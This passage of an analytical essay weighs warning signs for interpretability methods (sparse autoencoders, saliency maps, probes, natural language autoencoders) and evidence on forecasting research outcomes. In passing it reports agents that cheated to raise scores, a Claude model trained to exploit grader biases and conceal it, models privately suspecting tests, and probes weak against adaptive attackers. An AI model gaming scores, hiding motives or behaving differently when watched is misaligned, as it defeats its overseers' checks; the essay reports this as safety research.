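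Public excitement peaked in May 2024, when the New York Times covered the interpretability work on Claude on the day it came out. Casper suspected safety washing. One commenter replied that eye-catching results help to build interest in interpretability, which is a reasonable aim for a young field. Excitement predicts little by itself, because good and bad methods can both attract it, but it does affect how to interpret a lack of results. If nobody has found a use for a method after two years, that is worse news when hundreds of people have been trying than when three have. In mid-2024, people had been trying for only a few months.

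The last sign in this group, that people outside the method's own community rarely used it, was equally hard to interpret so early. Neel Nanda had accepted in December 2023 that mechanistic interpretability wasn't yet useful for anything else. Casper credited Marks and colleagues with a proof of concept on a practical task, but they were interpretability researchers too. At most, this sign predicted that practical uses would take a while.

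### The assumption that nobody listed

Whether SAEs would pay off also depended on a long chain of assumptions. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie criticized some of them in August 2023, and Chris Olah listed five further hurdles in July 2024. Forecasters could predict from the length of the chain that the most ambitious uses would fail, but not which assumption would be the cause.

Researchers trained SAEs because individual neurons seemed too tangled to study directly. This assumption was so widely shared that people seldom argued about it, and it may have been a weak point. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the apparent tangle was mostly a misreading. Cammarata and Olah had found the original example of superposition in 2019, in an image model that seemed to store a car feature among unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks that nothing later in the network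 reads the car feature back out, and that the model therefore wasn't storing it there. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately) had one main function. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

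*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) disputes how tidy this makes a model. It measured how many neurons a model must keep for each token to limit the increase in its loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number rose about twentyfold, so someone trying to interpret the largest model would have far more neurons to examine per token.

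If Cammarata is right, concepts may still be sparse directions, as SAE supporters assumed, but researchers could have found many of them without training an SAE. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that steering open models through their neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text, much as SAEs had been.

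This also casts doubt on the comparison with neurons that made SAEs look promising in 2023. Cammarata thinks early models looked tangled partly because the tools for studying them were weak. If so, neurons were a poor baseline partly because researchers couldn't yet interpret them well. However, the 2023 result came from a tiny model, and findings from much larger models may not apply to it.

### Saliency maps

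A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that seem to have influenced a classifier's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how much the score for a label such as "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly. A variant called Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network and produces sharper pictures. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), it looked like "a ground-breaking technology" when it came out.

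In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks memorised the training images and learned nothing that helped with new ones. Plain gradients and GradCAM were sensitive to both changes. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM gave nearly the same maps however many layers the team randomised. Their maps looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without using a model.

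Some other methods failed more subtly. Suppose a classifier scores a two-pixel image as 3x₁ − 2x₂, so the gradient is (3, −2). One popular method multiplies the gradient by the image, which gives a map of (15, 0) for the image (5, 0). Replacing the trained weights with random values of −1 and 4 changes the gradient to (−1, 4) and the map to (−5, 0). The first pixel still stands out because the second is blank in the image. Adebayo and colleagues found this pattern in practice. The outline of a bird stayed visible after they had randomised much of the network, even though the signs in the map no longer matched those in the original map.

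The main warning sign, visible for years, was that people judged saliency maps by whether they looked right. A map that traces the outline of a bird looks right whether or not the model used that outline. Adebayo and colleagues point out that visual appeal often guided the development of saliency methods, and that practitioners had few principled ways to choose among them.

The 2018 result is less clear-cut than its reputation suggests. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit. A correct map should highlight the digit, but a map from an untrained network might too, so the similarity between them wouldn't show whether the method works. They built tasks with a known right answer, such as a pair of photographs showing an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined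 the label. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one. Yona and Greenfeld agreed that a map that doesn't depend on the model is useless for debugging. But they objected that the choice of images can determine whether a method passes, and that passing is too easy to show that a method is good.

Tests on practical tasks were also discouraging. In *EIS IV* (2023), Casper describes a test of 16 methods on image classifiers with a trojan, a hidden trigger that makes the classifier give a chosen wrong answer. Each method produces a map of the image, which should highlight the trigger. Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but all except one almost always did worse than a blank map. This result is less bad than it sounds because, as Casper acknowledges, a map can score worse than a blank one and still be informative.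 If the trigger covers 4% of the pixels, a blank map has an average error of 0.04. A map that marks the trigger perfectly but has faint values of 0.05 everywhere else has an average error of 0.048, even though anybody looking at it would find the trigger at once.

Saliency maps had some uses. Casper knew of one case in which people had learned something new about a model from saliency maps, which helped them write text that fooled a language classifier. *Explanation Alignment* reports a method based on saliency maps that detected spurious correlations in experiments on nearly 200 image classifiers. Saliency maps also stayed popular despite the criticism. Three years after the 2018 study, *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) described this family of methods as "exceedingly popular", with "little systematic evaluation".

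Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a new kind of saliency map and runs the test on it, and other researchers have applied the same idea to SAEs.

### Linear probes

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced probes and compared them to thermometers that measure many parts of a network at once. They trained a linear classifier on each layer of an image network to predict what the image showed, without changing the network. Training these classifiers takes little compute and can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally the best.

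Alain and Bengio tested their probes on images that the probes hadn't seen in training. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% near the end. They also probed a small network for handwritten digits before training it, and its random layers alone cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. The first paper on probes therefore already included a random baseline, which showed that a probe can do well on a network that has learned nothing.

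In 2016 nobody knew whether probes would be very useful. Alain and Bengio offered them as a way to build intuition and diagnose problems in training, and didn't compare them with rival tools. Researchers in other fields gradually adopted them. *LPASS* (2025), which uses probes to help find security flaws in code, lists earlier work that used them to study document ranking, hallucination and sycophancy.

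The clearest benefit to safety came about nine years after the first paper. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes made about as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash did when prompted to classify the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, because the probes use activations that the monitored model has already computed. The error was lower still when the probe classified the clear cases and Gemini classified the uncertain 8%, though the error bars were wide. Google has deployed probes informed by this work in Gemini.

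The probes have serious limits. Existing designs trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, so the team had to change how a probe combines its scores across tokens. None of the team's techniques did much to stop attackers who adapt to the defence. Still, the work meets Casper's standard for useful engineering. One of the team's starting designs was the attention-weighted probe that Kantamneni and colleagues had introduced while looking for a fair baseline for SAEs.

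### Comparing the three cases

The table shows how far each warning sign applied to each method before its outcome was clear.

| Warning sign | SAEs, mid-2024 | Saliency maps, before the 2018 study | Linear probes, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strong baselines | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Hand-picked examples | Partly | Yes | No |
| Progress on proxy measures only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Much of the model left unexplained | Yes | Yes | Yes |
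| Long chain of assumptions | Yes | No | No |
| High cost before first use | Yes | No | No |
| Excitement | Among the public | Among researchers | Little |
| Little outside use | Yes | No | Yes |

Saliency maps and SAEs differed from probes most clearly in their reliance on hand-picked examples and proxy measures, which make it hard for researchers to discover that they are wrong. When testing probes, Alain and Bengio could have found that the error rose in deeper layers, and would have had to report it. Someone who judges a saliency map by eye, or an SAE by its reconstruction error, can keep improving it for years without learning whether it is useful. Weak baselines were another sign, but they separate the methods less clearly because the first probe paper had a random baseline but no rival method.

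SAEs take more compute than probes and depend on a longer chain of assumptions. But these two signals would not have predicted the problems with saliency maps, which take little compute and depend on few assumptions. The amount of behaviour a method leaves unexplained doesn't predict the outcomes either. A probe explains less of a model than an SAE does, but this matters only for uses that require a complete explanation.

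Early adoption by practitioners was a misleading signal. Saliency maps were widely adopted, and Adebayo and colleagues mention a system that used Guided Backpropagation to detect shadows in ultrasound images, while almost nobody used probes in 2016. Adoption is good evidence only when users have measured whether the tool helps them, as Google did before putting probes into Gemini.

Several of the signs also fit young methods that later succeeded. Large language models took enormous amounts of compute before anyone had a product to sell. Neural networks had few users in computer vision until one won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. A funder who treated high cost or a lack of users as disqualifying would have rejected both. The signs about measurement are more reliable here, because ImageNet was a shared test with known answers and the neural network's wide margin of victory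 was hard to dispute.

Another explanation for the contrast between probes and SAEs is that people asked much less of probes. Detecting one property is easier than listing all of a model's thoughts. The warning signs may partly reflect how ambitious a project is, in which case a funder who avoids them will end up with a portfolio of modest tools. That might be fine, but the funder should choose it deliberately.

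### From warning signs to a probability

Bayes' rule shows how much a warning sign should lower the estimated chance that a method will pay off. Using made-up figures, suppose a funder thinks that 25 of every 100 methods like SAEs will pay off. Suppose also that the headline papers lack a strong baseline comparison for 40% of the methods that will pay off and for 80% of those that won't. Then 70 of the 100 methods lack the comparison, 10 that will pay off and 60 that won't, so a method without one has about a 14% chance of paying off, down from 25%.

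Next, a team that wants the method to succeed tests it on a practical task, and the method fails. Suppose this happens to 20% of the remaining methods that will pay off and 60% of those that won't.

| What the funder knows | Will pay off | Won't pay off | Chance of payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| No strong baseline comparison | 10 | 60 | 14% |
| It also failed a friendly test | 2 | 36 | 5% |

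It is quicker to do this with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A chance of 25% means odds of 1 to 3. The missing baseline has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.8, or ½, which makes the odds 1 to 6. The failed test has a ratio of 0.2/0.6, or ⅓, which makes them 1 to 18.

A failure is stronger evidence against a method when the team testing it wanted it to succeed. Supporters usually try several versions before giving up, as Google DeepMind did when it retrained its SAEs on chat data, so a good method is less likely to fail when they test it. A sceptic might stop after the first attempt. Good methods would then fail more often, and the likelihood ratio would be closer to 1.

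A good early sign can change a forecast more than a bad one. Suppose 25 of 100 projects will succeed, and 60% of the successes but only 20% of the failures include a strong baseline comparison. Then 15 successes and 15 failures include one, so a funder who sees a strong comparison should raise the estimated chance of success from 25% to 50%. Without one, the estimate should fall only to about 14%.

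### Why the ratios can't simply be multiplied

A funder who gave each of the eight warning signs a likelihood ratio of ½ and multiplied them would get odds of 1 to 768, or a chance of about 0.1%. The evidence doesn't justify that much confidence, because multiplying is correct only if each sign would be just as informative to someone who already knew about the others, and these signs tend to occur together. For example, a team that is still exploring a method will often skip baselines, show its best examples and report proxy measures.

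Suppose 10 of the 70 methods without a baseline comparison will pay off, and that across all methods, 40% of future successes and 80% of future failures rely on hand-picked examples. If the two signs were independent, 4 of the 10 successes and 48 of the 60 failures would have both, and the chance of a payoff would fall from 14% to 8%. But teams that skip baselines may nearly always hand-pick their examples too. If 8 of the 10 and 54 of the 60 have both signs, the chance is 8 in 62, or 13%, so the second sign barely changes the funder's estimate.

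Even the fall to 5% in the table depends on an assumption of this kind. A missing baseline comparison lowers the chance of success mainly because it suggests that the comparison would go badly. Once somebody has run the comparison, its earlier absence may add no information. In that case, the funder should return to the original 25% and use only the failed test, which leaves 5 of the 25 future successes and 45 of the 75 future failures, a 10% chance of success. The 5% figure is right only if the missing comparison revealed something else, such as that the team seldom checks its own work.

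A funder could group the signs by cause and count each group once. For SAEs, that would mean one update for weak measurement and perhaps a smaller one for the length of the chain and the cost.

### Three cases, chosen afterwards

These probabilities are invented because three cases can't supply real ones. A standard correction for small samples adds two imaginary cases each to the successes and the failures, one with the warning sign and one without. This example uses reliance on proxy measures as the sign and counts SAEs and saliency maps as failures, although both have found uses. Both failures had the sign, which the correction turns into 3 in 4. The one success didn't, which becomes 1 in 3. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.44, which would lower a starting chance of success of 25% to 13%. Finding one successful method that had relied on proxies in its early years would raise the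 result to 18%. Finding two would raise it to 21%, so the sign would hardly matter.

A bigger problem is how the cases were chosen. SAEs were included because they disappointed people, saliency maps because of a famous critical study, and probes because they beat SAEs. Modest, carefully measured methods from 2016 that needed few resources and led nowhere don't come to mind, and neither do methods that quietly succeeded despite having every warning sign. Including either kind would weaken the apparent link between the warning signs and the outcome. A fairer study would take every interpretability method published in a given year, have people who don't know the outcomes record the warning signs in the original papers, and only then have them look up what happened.

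The signs look more decisive in hindsight than they were. Most were recorded before the outcome, but the people who recorded them didn't draw the conclusion that now seems obvious. Casper had listed more of them than anyone, yet in October 2024 he was still advising people to bet on SAEs.

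## How well can people or AI models predict research results?

Casper's advice to bet on SAEs was one person's forecast about one method, so it can't show how reliable research forecasts are in general. Other evidence suggests that accuracy depends on what is being predicted. Forecasters can often predict the result of a well-defined experiment better than chance, and AI models are improving at it. Reviewers and models are much less reliable at ranking research proposals. Funders care most about what a whole research agenda will be worth in several years, and hardly anyone has tested how well people or models can predict that.

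### Predicting one experiment

Much of the evidence on human forecasters comes from replications, which repeat a published study to see whether the result holds. SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, involved 865 researchers and a sample of 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. According to the Population Association of America's summary, *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026), experts were reasonably accurate at forecasting which findings would replicate. About half of the attempted replications succeeded.

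Prediction markets can also predict which findings will replicate, but their prices tend to be too high. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) reports that market prices were closely related to whether each of 70 findings replicated, but were too optimistic overall. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker results for classic psychology findings. Prices had a correlation of 0.43 with the outcomes (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.69). Average survey answers had a correlation of 0.26, with an interval that included zero.

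Language models can also predict the results of some experiments on people. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments from the economics literature. But the model may have seen some of those results in training, and it was less accurate on topics such as ethnicity and social norms.

Experiments on AI are closer to the SAE case. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave forecasters two ideas for the same goal, such as two ways to jailbreak a model, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Whether an SAE probe would beat an ordinary probe was a question of this kind.

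The human experts did no better than chance. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing and had five of them judge each of 45 pairs in their own area. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs. Even picking the most accurate researcher on each topic after seeing the answers raised the score to only 60%. The team also trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier comparisons and let it look up older papers. This system was right on 29 of the 45 pairs. Its seven-pair lead could be partly luck, but it also scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs and 63.6% on ideas from unpublished projects.

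Training GPT-4.1 on outcomes alone raised its accuracy from about 51% to 77%, but training it to write out its reasoning first left its accuracy at 48%. The model seems to have learned patterns that it couldn't express in written reasoning.

Wen and colleagues also conclude that untrained models guess at random, but this is less certain. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the two ideas, and counted the answer as wrong if the model chose a different idea the second time. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule, so a score of about 50% may reflect some knowledge.

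If experts can't tell which of two methods in their own field will perform better, some of the people who correctly doubted that SAEs would beat simpler tools may have been lucky. But the experts in Wen and colleagues' study spent an average of nine minutes on each pair, while people like Segerie had thought about interpretability for much longer.

Giving a forecaster records of past experiments can improve predictions more than using a better forecaster. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 results from experiments on training and running AI models, which had used about 172,000 hours on H100 chips. They asked language models to predict how much new changes would help, then measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual gains. Claude Opus 5's average correlation was 0.51 without records and 0.77 with records from the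 same setting.

In one of these settings, the team compared 13 models. The weakest model with records had a correlation of 0.64, slightly higher than the strongest model without them (0.62). Having a model reason for longer raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it records raised the correlation to 0.89.

Records from other settings helped less and could be misleading. A simple method based on similar past experiments predicted that a change involving the Muon optimizer would improve a small model, Nanochat, by 0.018 on the team's scale. The change instead made Nanochat worse by 0.036, because its standard setup already used Muon. Without seeing any records, Claude had predicted that it would get worse by 0.035.

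Interpretability has no comparable collection of results, partly because researchers often don't publish their failures. A funder who wants better forecasts might therefore get more from paying researchers to record failed experiments than from paying for more expert opinions.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) asked AI models to predict the scores of 1,173 AI experiments, given the earlier results from the same project. It divided each error by the typical change in score from one experiment to the next, so an error of 0.5 means half a typical change. Predicting no change in score gave an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because repeating an experiment with different random numbers changes its score. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by October 2030.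 The test did not compare models with people.

### Ranking proposals

Funders usually choose among proposals that each contain many possible experiments, and they never learn what the rejected proposals would have achieved. Large studies of how well reviewers choose have used grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *Big Names or Big Ideas*, Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 funded grants and found that a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications.

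Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016). They looked only at the 102,740 grants that reviewers had ranked in the top 20%, because the NIH had become much more selective. Among these grants, scores predicted productivity poorly.

Reviewers may still be able to reject weak proposals even if they can't rank the strong ones. Suppose that scores and later output both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.4 across all proposals. Among the 20% with the best scores, the correlation would be only about 0.2, because these proposals differ much less in their scores. Citations are also an imperfect measure of value. The early SAE papers attracted a lot of attention before anyone had shown that SAEs could beat a probe.

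*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four scoring each proposal. At first the researchers barely agreed. When one preferred one proposal to another, others shared that preference only 53% of the time. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, agreement rose to 68% for judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence, but there was still no clear agreement on the less confident judgements.

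For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. They estimated that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time.

Even that 60% is weak evidence of skill. The team tested 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would typically have scored about 60%. Fable 5's score did rise from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which suggests that it wasn't only guessing. It also scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found that on such pairs models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, even though they were instructed not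 to.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but they scored near chance on TASTE.

The benchmark may underestimate both people and models. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objected that this was too little for a considered opinion. Researchers who often disagree may also still have some skill. If two researchers are each right 62% of the time and make independent mistakes, they will agree only 53% of the time (0.62² + 0.38² ≈ 0.53). A majority of five such researchers would be right 72% of the time. But experts who have read the same papers probably make many of the same mistakes, and the majorities of five in Wen and colleagues' study did no better than chance.

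Agreement with experts also doesn't show that a model can predict which research will pay off, because nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were worth funding. If someone had built a benchmark of expert preferences in early 2024, when two leading laboratories had made SAEs a priority, the experts might well have preferred SAE proposals to proposals on linear probes. A model could then have got a perfect score by making the same wrong choices.

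### Forecasting what a grant would change

FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, has tried to predict whether outsiders will use a project's work, which is closer to what a donor needs to know. Its *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* covers 18 AI safety proposals that were open to donors at the end of July 2026. For each one, the company's forecaster estimated the chance of uptake by the end of 2028, meaning that someone outside the project had taken a publicly documented action that required significant resources and relied on the project's new work. For Transluce, which builds tools for overseeing AI, two leading laboratories or government institutes would have to document their use of its tools in official evaluations.

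The forecaster estimated the chance of uptake if the donor gave none, part, or all of the amount sought. The estimate for giving nothing took into account that other donors might give money instead. The table covers five of the proposals, and its last column shows the grant divided by the gain in percentage points.

| Project | Full grant | Chance of uptake without it | Chance with it | Cost per point |
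|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | $5,000 |
| ControlAI | $1 million | 39% | 70% | $32,000 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | $57,000 |
| Transluce | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% | $196,000 |
| Timaeus | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | $196,000 |

A donor who looked only at the chance of success would choose Tarbell, but it would probably succeed without the grant. The benefit of a grant depends on the difference it makes:

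expected benefit = (chance with the grant − chance without it) × value of the outcome

Cost per point alone can't rank the projects, because their outcomes aren't equally valuable. ControlAI needs 250 parliamentarians to support its campaign statements, while Timaeus needs two outside safety groups to use or extend its methods. But comparing the costs makes a donor consider how much each outcome would have to be worth to justify the grant.

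Nobody will know how accurate these forecasts are until the end of 2028. FutureSearch says its forecaster has outperformed leading AI agents on thousands of other questions, but it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It also gave three of the proposals to an ordinary Claude Code agent. For the chance of uptake without a grant, the two systems gave 21% and 25% for Transluce, 39% and 55% for ControlAI, and 11% and 28% for a project on verifying how AI models are trained. The last two pairs differ by more than 13 points, the median gain from a full grant across the 18 proposals. Some errors may cancel out when a donor subtracts one of a system's forecasts from another, but FutureSearch hasn't shown that they do.

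Uptake is also a poor stand-in for payoff in interpretability. A forecaster in late 2023 could have given SAEs a very high chance of uptake, and been right, without knowing whether they would beat a probe. FutureSearch acknowledges that uptake isn't the same as impact. A donor could still use its approach to forecast a different outcome, such as whether a method will beat a named baseline by a given date. The company's 54 forecasts cost only $57, so trying several outcomes would be cheap.

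### Predicting an agenda's value years ahead

Studies of longer-term forecasts mostly test predictions of whether something will happen, not whether it will be valuable. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested people on 100 scientific events. They were right on 73% of yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would occur, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, an old model whose score reveals little about how current ones would compare. Many of the events had already happened when people answered. They were told to skip any they recognised, but half-remembered news may have helped them.

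*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) compared models' predictions with the papers that later appeared. One model did well partly by making broader predictions, which match more papers, and the study does not establish whether models can anticipate specific new ideas. Even a perfect forecast of this kind would be of limited use to a funder. Someone could have correctly predicted in mid-2023 that many papers on SAEs would soon appear without knowing whether the field should pursue them.

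It would be hard to find out who is good at forecasting an agenda's value. If a forecaster judged 65% of agendas correctly, researchers would need about 70 agendas with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that the forecaster does better than guessing. Jaffe and Sherburn had 1,173 experiments to work with, but interpretability has far fewer than 70 agendas whose value is settled. People still disagree about the value of SAEs, three years after the first major papers. Forecasters therefore get little feedback to learn from.

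A research agenda's value also depends on events outside it, such as whether models' written reasoning stays informative. A forecaster who correctly predicted the result of every sparse autoencoder (SAE) experiment could still have misjudged the value of SAEs by failing to foresee how the alternatives would change.

A funder should therefore give little weight to anyone's overall probability that an agenda will pay off, and more to forecasts about the experiments the agenda depends on. A forecaster can't have a track record on a question as broad as "Will SAEs make AI safer?" The question "Will a probe on 20 latents detect unfamiliar harmful requests better than a dense probe?" is much closer to those on which forecasters have shown some skill, and someone can answer it by running the experiment.

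### Testing instead of forecasting

Forecasts are most valuable when tests are expensive. Suppose that one of 16 ideas is much better than the others and that a funder can afford to test three. Three ideas chosen at random would include the best one 19% of the time. A forecaster who ranks the best idea in the top three half the time would raise that to 50%. If tests became cheap enough to try all 16, the funder would no longer need the forecaster to find the best idea.

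AI agents have made some alignment experiments very cheap, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner showed in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, in small open models. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chip.

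For comparison, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* also collected 30 ideas for seven of the failures from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in technical AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours, at $150 an hour. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

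The agents may not have had better judgement than the researchers, because only the agents could revise their methods after seeing the results. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good, measurement noise alone would make the top one look more than two and a half standard deviations better than average. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison is unequal. They also tested the methods on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen and in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The methods still improved on the original models in nearly all cases, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

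Another part of the experiment shows more directly that forecasting matters less when ideas are easy to test. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose the direction in 30 others, and both groups reached similar scores. When the agents could try many methods and drop the bad ones, it hardly mattered who had chosen the first one.

*TasteVal* gives a more even comparison, because its human experts could revise their plans too. Jaffe and Sherburn asked 24 experts and a range of models to design experiments for eight AI research tasks, and the same AI coding agent ran everyone's experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert attempts to reach the same score, although the estimate is imprecise. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

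This success depends on having a clear score to improve. In four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the model had to work out what counted as progress. Claude Opus 5.0 was only about half as efficient on these, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. The dependence on a clear score may help explain why models do well on *TasteVal*, where they learn from each result, and badly on TASTE, where they have to judge a proposal without seeing any results.

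Researchers could have tested earlier whether SAEs would beat simpler tools. Once Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in mid-2024, they could compare SAE probes with ordinary ones without paying to train an SAE, but the main comparisons appeared only in early 2025. A funder who had paid for those comparisons in 2024 would have learned more from them than from a better estimate of the odds that SAEs would win.

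Some questions in AI safety can't be tested yet, such as how well a detector will catch scheming in a future model. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could lead people to believe a dangerously misaligned model is safe, even if the AI agents doing the research aren't trying to sabotage the work.

Experiments that are cheap to run still take effort to interpret. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact. In each project, agents produced a couple of hundred batches of work full of jargon, and researchers who looked through them often misunderstood what had happened. Some agents cheated when told to raise a score, and others improved the score in ways that missed the purpose of the task. A funder who relies on such experiments still has to judge whether the score measures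 anything that matters. SAE researchers misjudged this when they relied on reconstruction error.

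## What do the same signals say about today's bets?

One of the most prominent new methods of 2026 is also trained to minimize reconstruction error. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turns an activation into a few paragraphs of English, then tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Unlike the main SAE papers of 2023, the study that introduced NLAs tested them on a practical task and against other tools. The other leading bets of late 2026 are activation oracles, which answer questions about activations; the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into single words; low-compute probes that monitor deployed models; and the study of single neurons, which SAEs were meant to replace.

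### Natural language autoencoders

An NLA starts as two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only that description and outputs an activation. Neither copy can do its job at first, so the researchers have Claude read snippets of text and guess what a model would be thinking about at the end of each one, then train the verbalizer to write such guesses and the reconstructor to read them. After this training, the reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning then raises the figure to between 60% and 80% by rewarding the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not those descriptions are true.

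The most practical success so far involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. One such prompt mentioned vodka, but the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the model reached the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", and seemed to treat the user as a native Russian speaker. The team therefore suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had been left in the original language.

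Tracing a fault in a commercial model is close to level 4 on Casper's scale, which is useful engineering. To reach level 4, an NLA would have to beat an obvious alternative, such as searching the training data for answers written in a different language from their prompts.

The team ran a controlled comparison of interpretability tools on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Researchers had trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases of the models that grade AI answers, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An AI auditor won if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting the graders. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, and auditors with other interpretability tools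 won less than 3%. An SAE trained on the same general text as the NLA had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for the underlying motive.

A 13% success rate is more useful than it seems if the auditor can try again. In ten independent runs, at least one would succeed 75% of the time, compared with 26% at a 3% success rate, but someone would have to recognise the correct report among the ten.

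This is better early evidence than SAEs had, although some choices favoured the NLA. The researchers placed it at a layer where earlier work had located the relevant concept, and NLAs at a later layer didn't mention the graders' biases in general. When auditors could search the documents from the model's first stage of training, search worked well by itself and the NLA added nothing. An auditor of a real model may not know which layer to read or which data to search. Because researchers had planted the motive, the result is at level 3, a demonstration on a chosen case.

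Anthropic also uses NLAs to find cases where Claude suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The descriptions showed such suspicion on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript as showing suspicion if any of 50 sampled activations produced a description that mentioned a test. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, this rule would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts, so the low rate in ordinary conversations is reassuring.

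Two interventions provide stronger evidence. Steering Claude towards the idea of being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations tried, and making the prompts more realistic did not raise it on any of eleven. But the team accepts that a linear probe, or asking Claude afterwards, might also work. Without comparing the NLA with these methods, it is hard to know how much it adds.

### How much of a description is invented?

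NLAs often describe things that aren't there. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, when the Opus 4.6 NLA makes claims about the text the model was reading, it is right 64% of the time about themes, 28% about named people or things, and 24% about details. Researchers can check these claims against the text, but they can't check claims about the model's unspoken thoughts in the same way.

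The same post reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers trained one NLA as usual and warm-started another on deliberate falsehoods.

| Warm start | Variance explained after training | Correct claims after warm start | Correct claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
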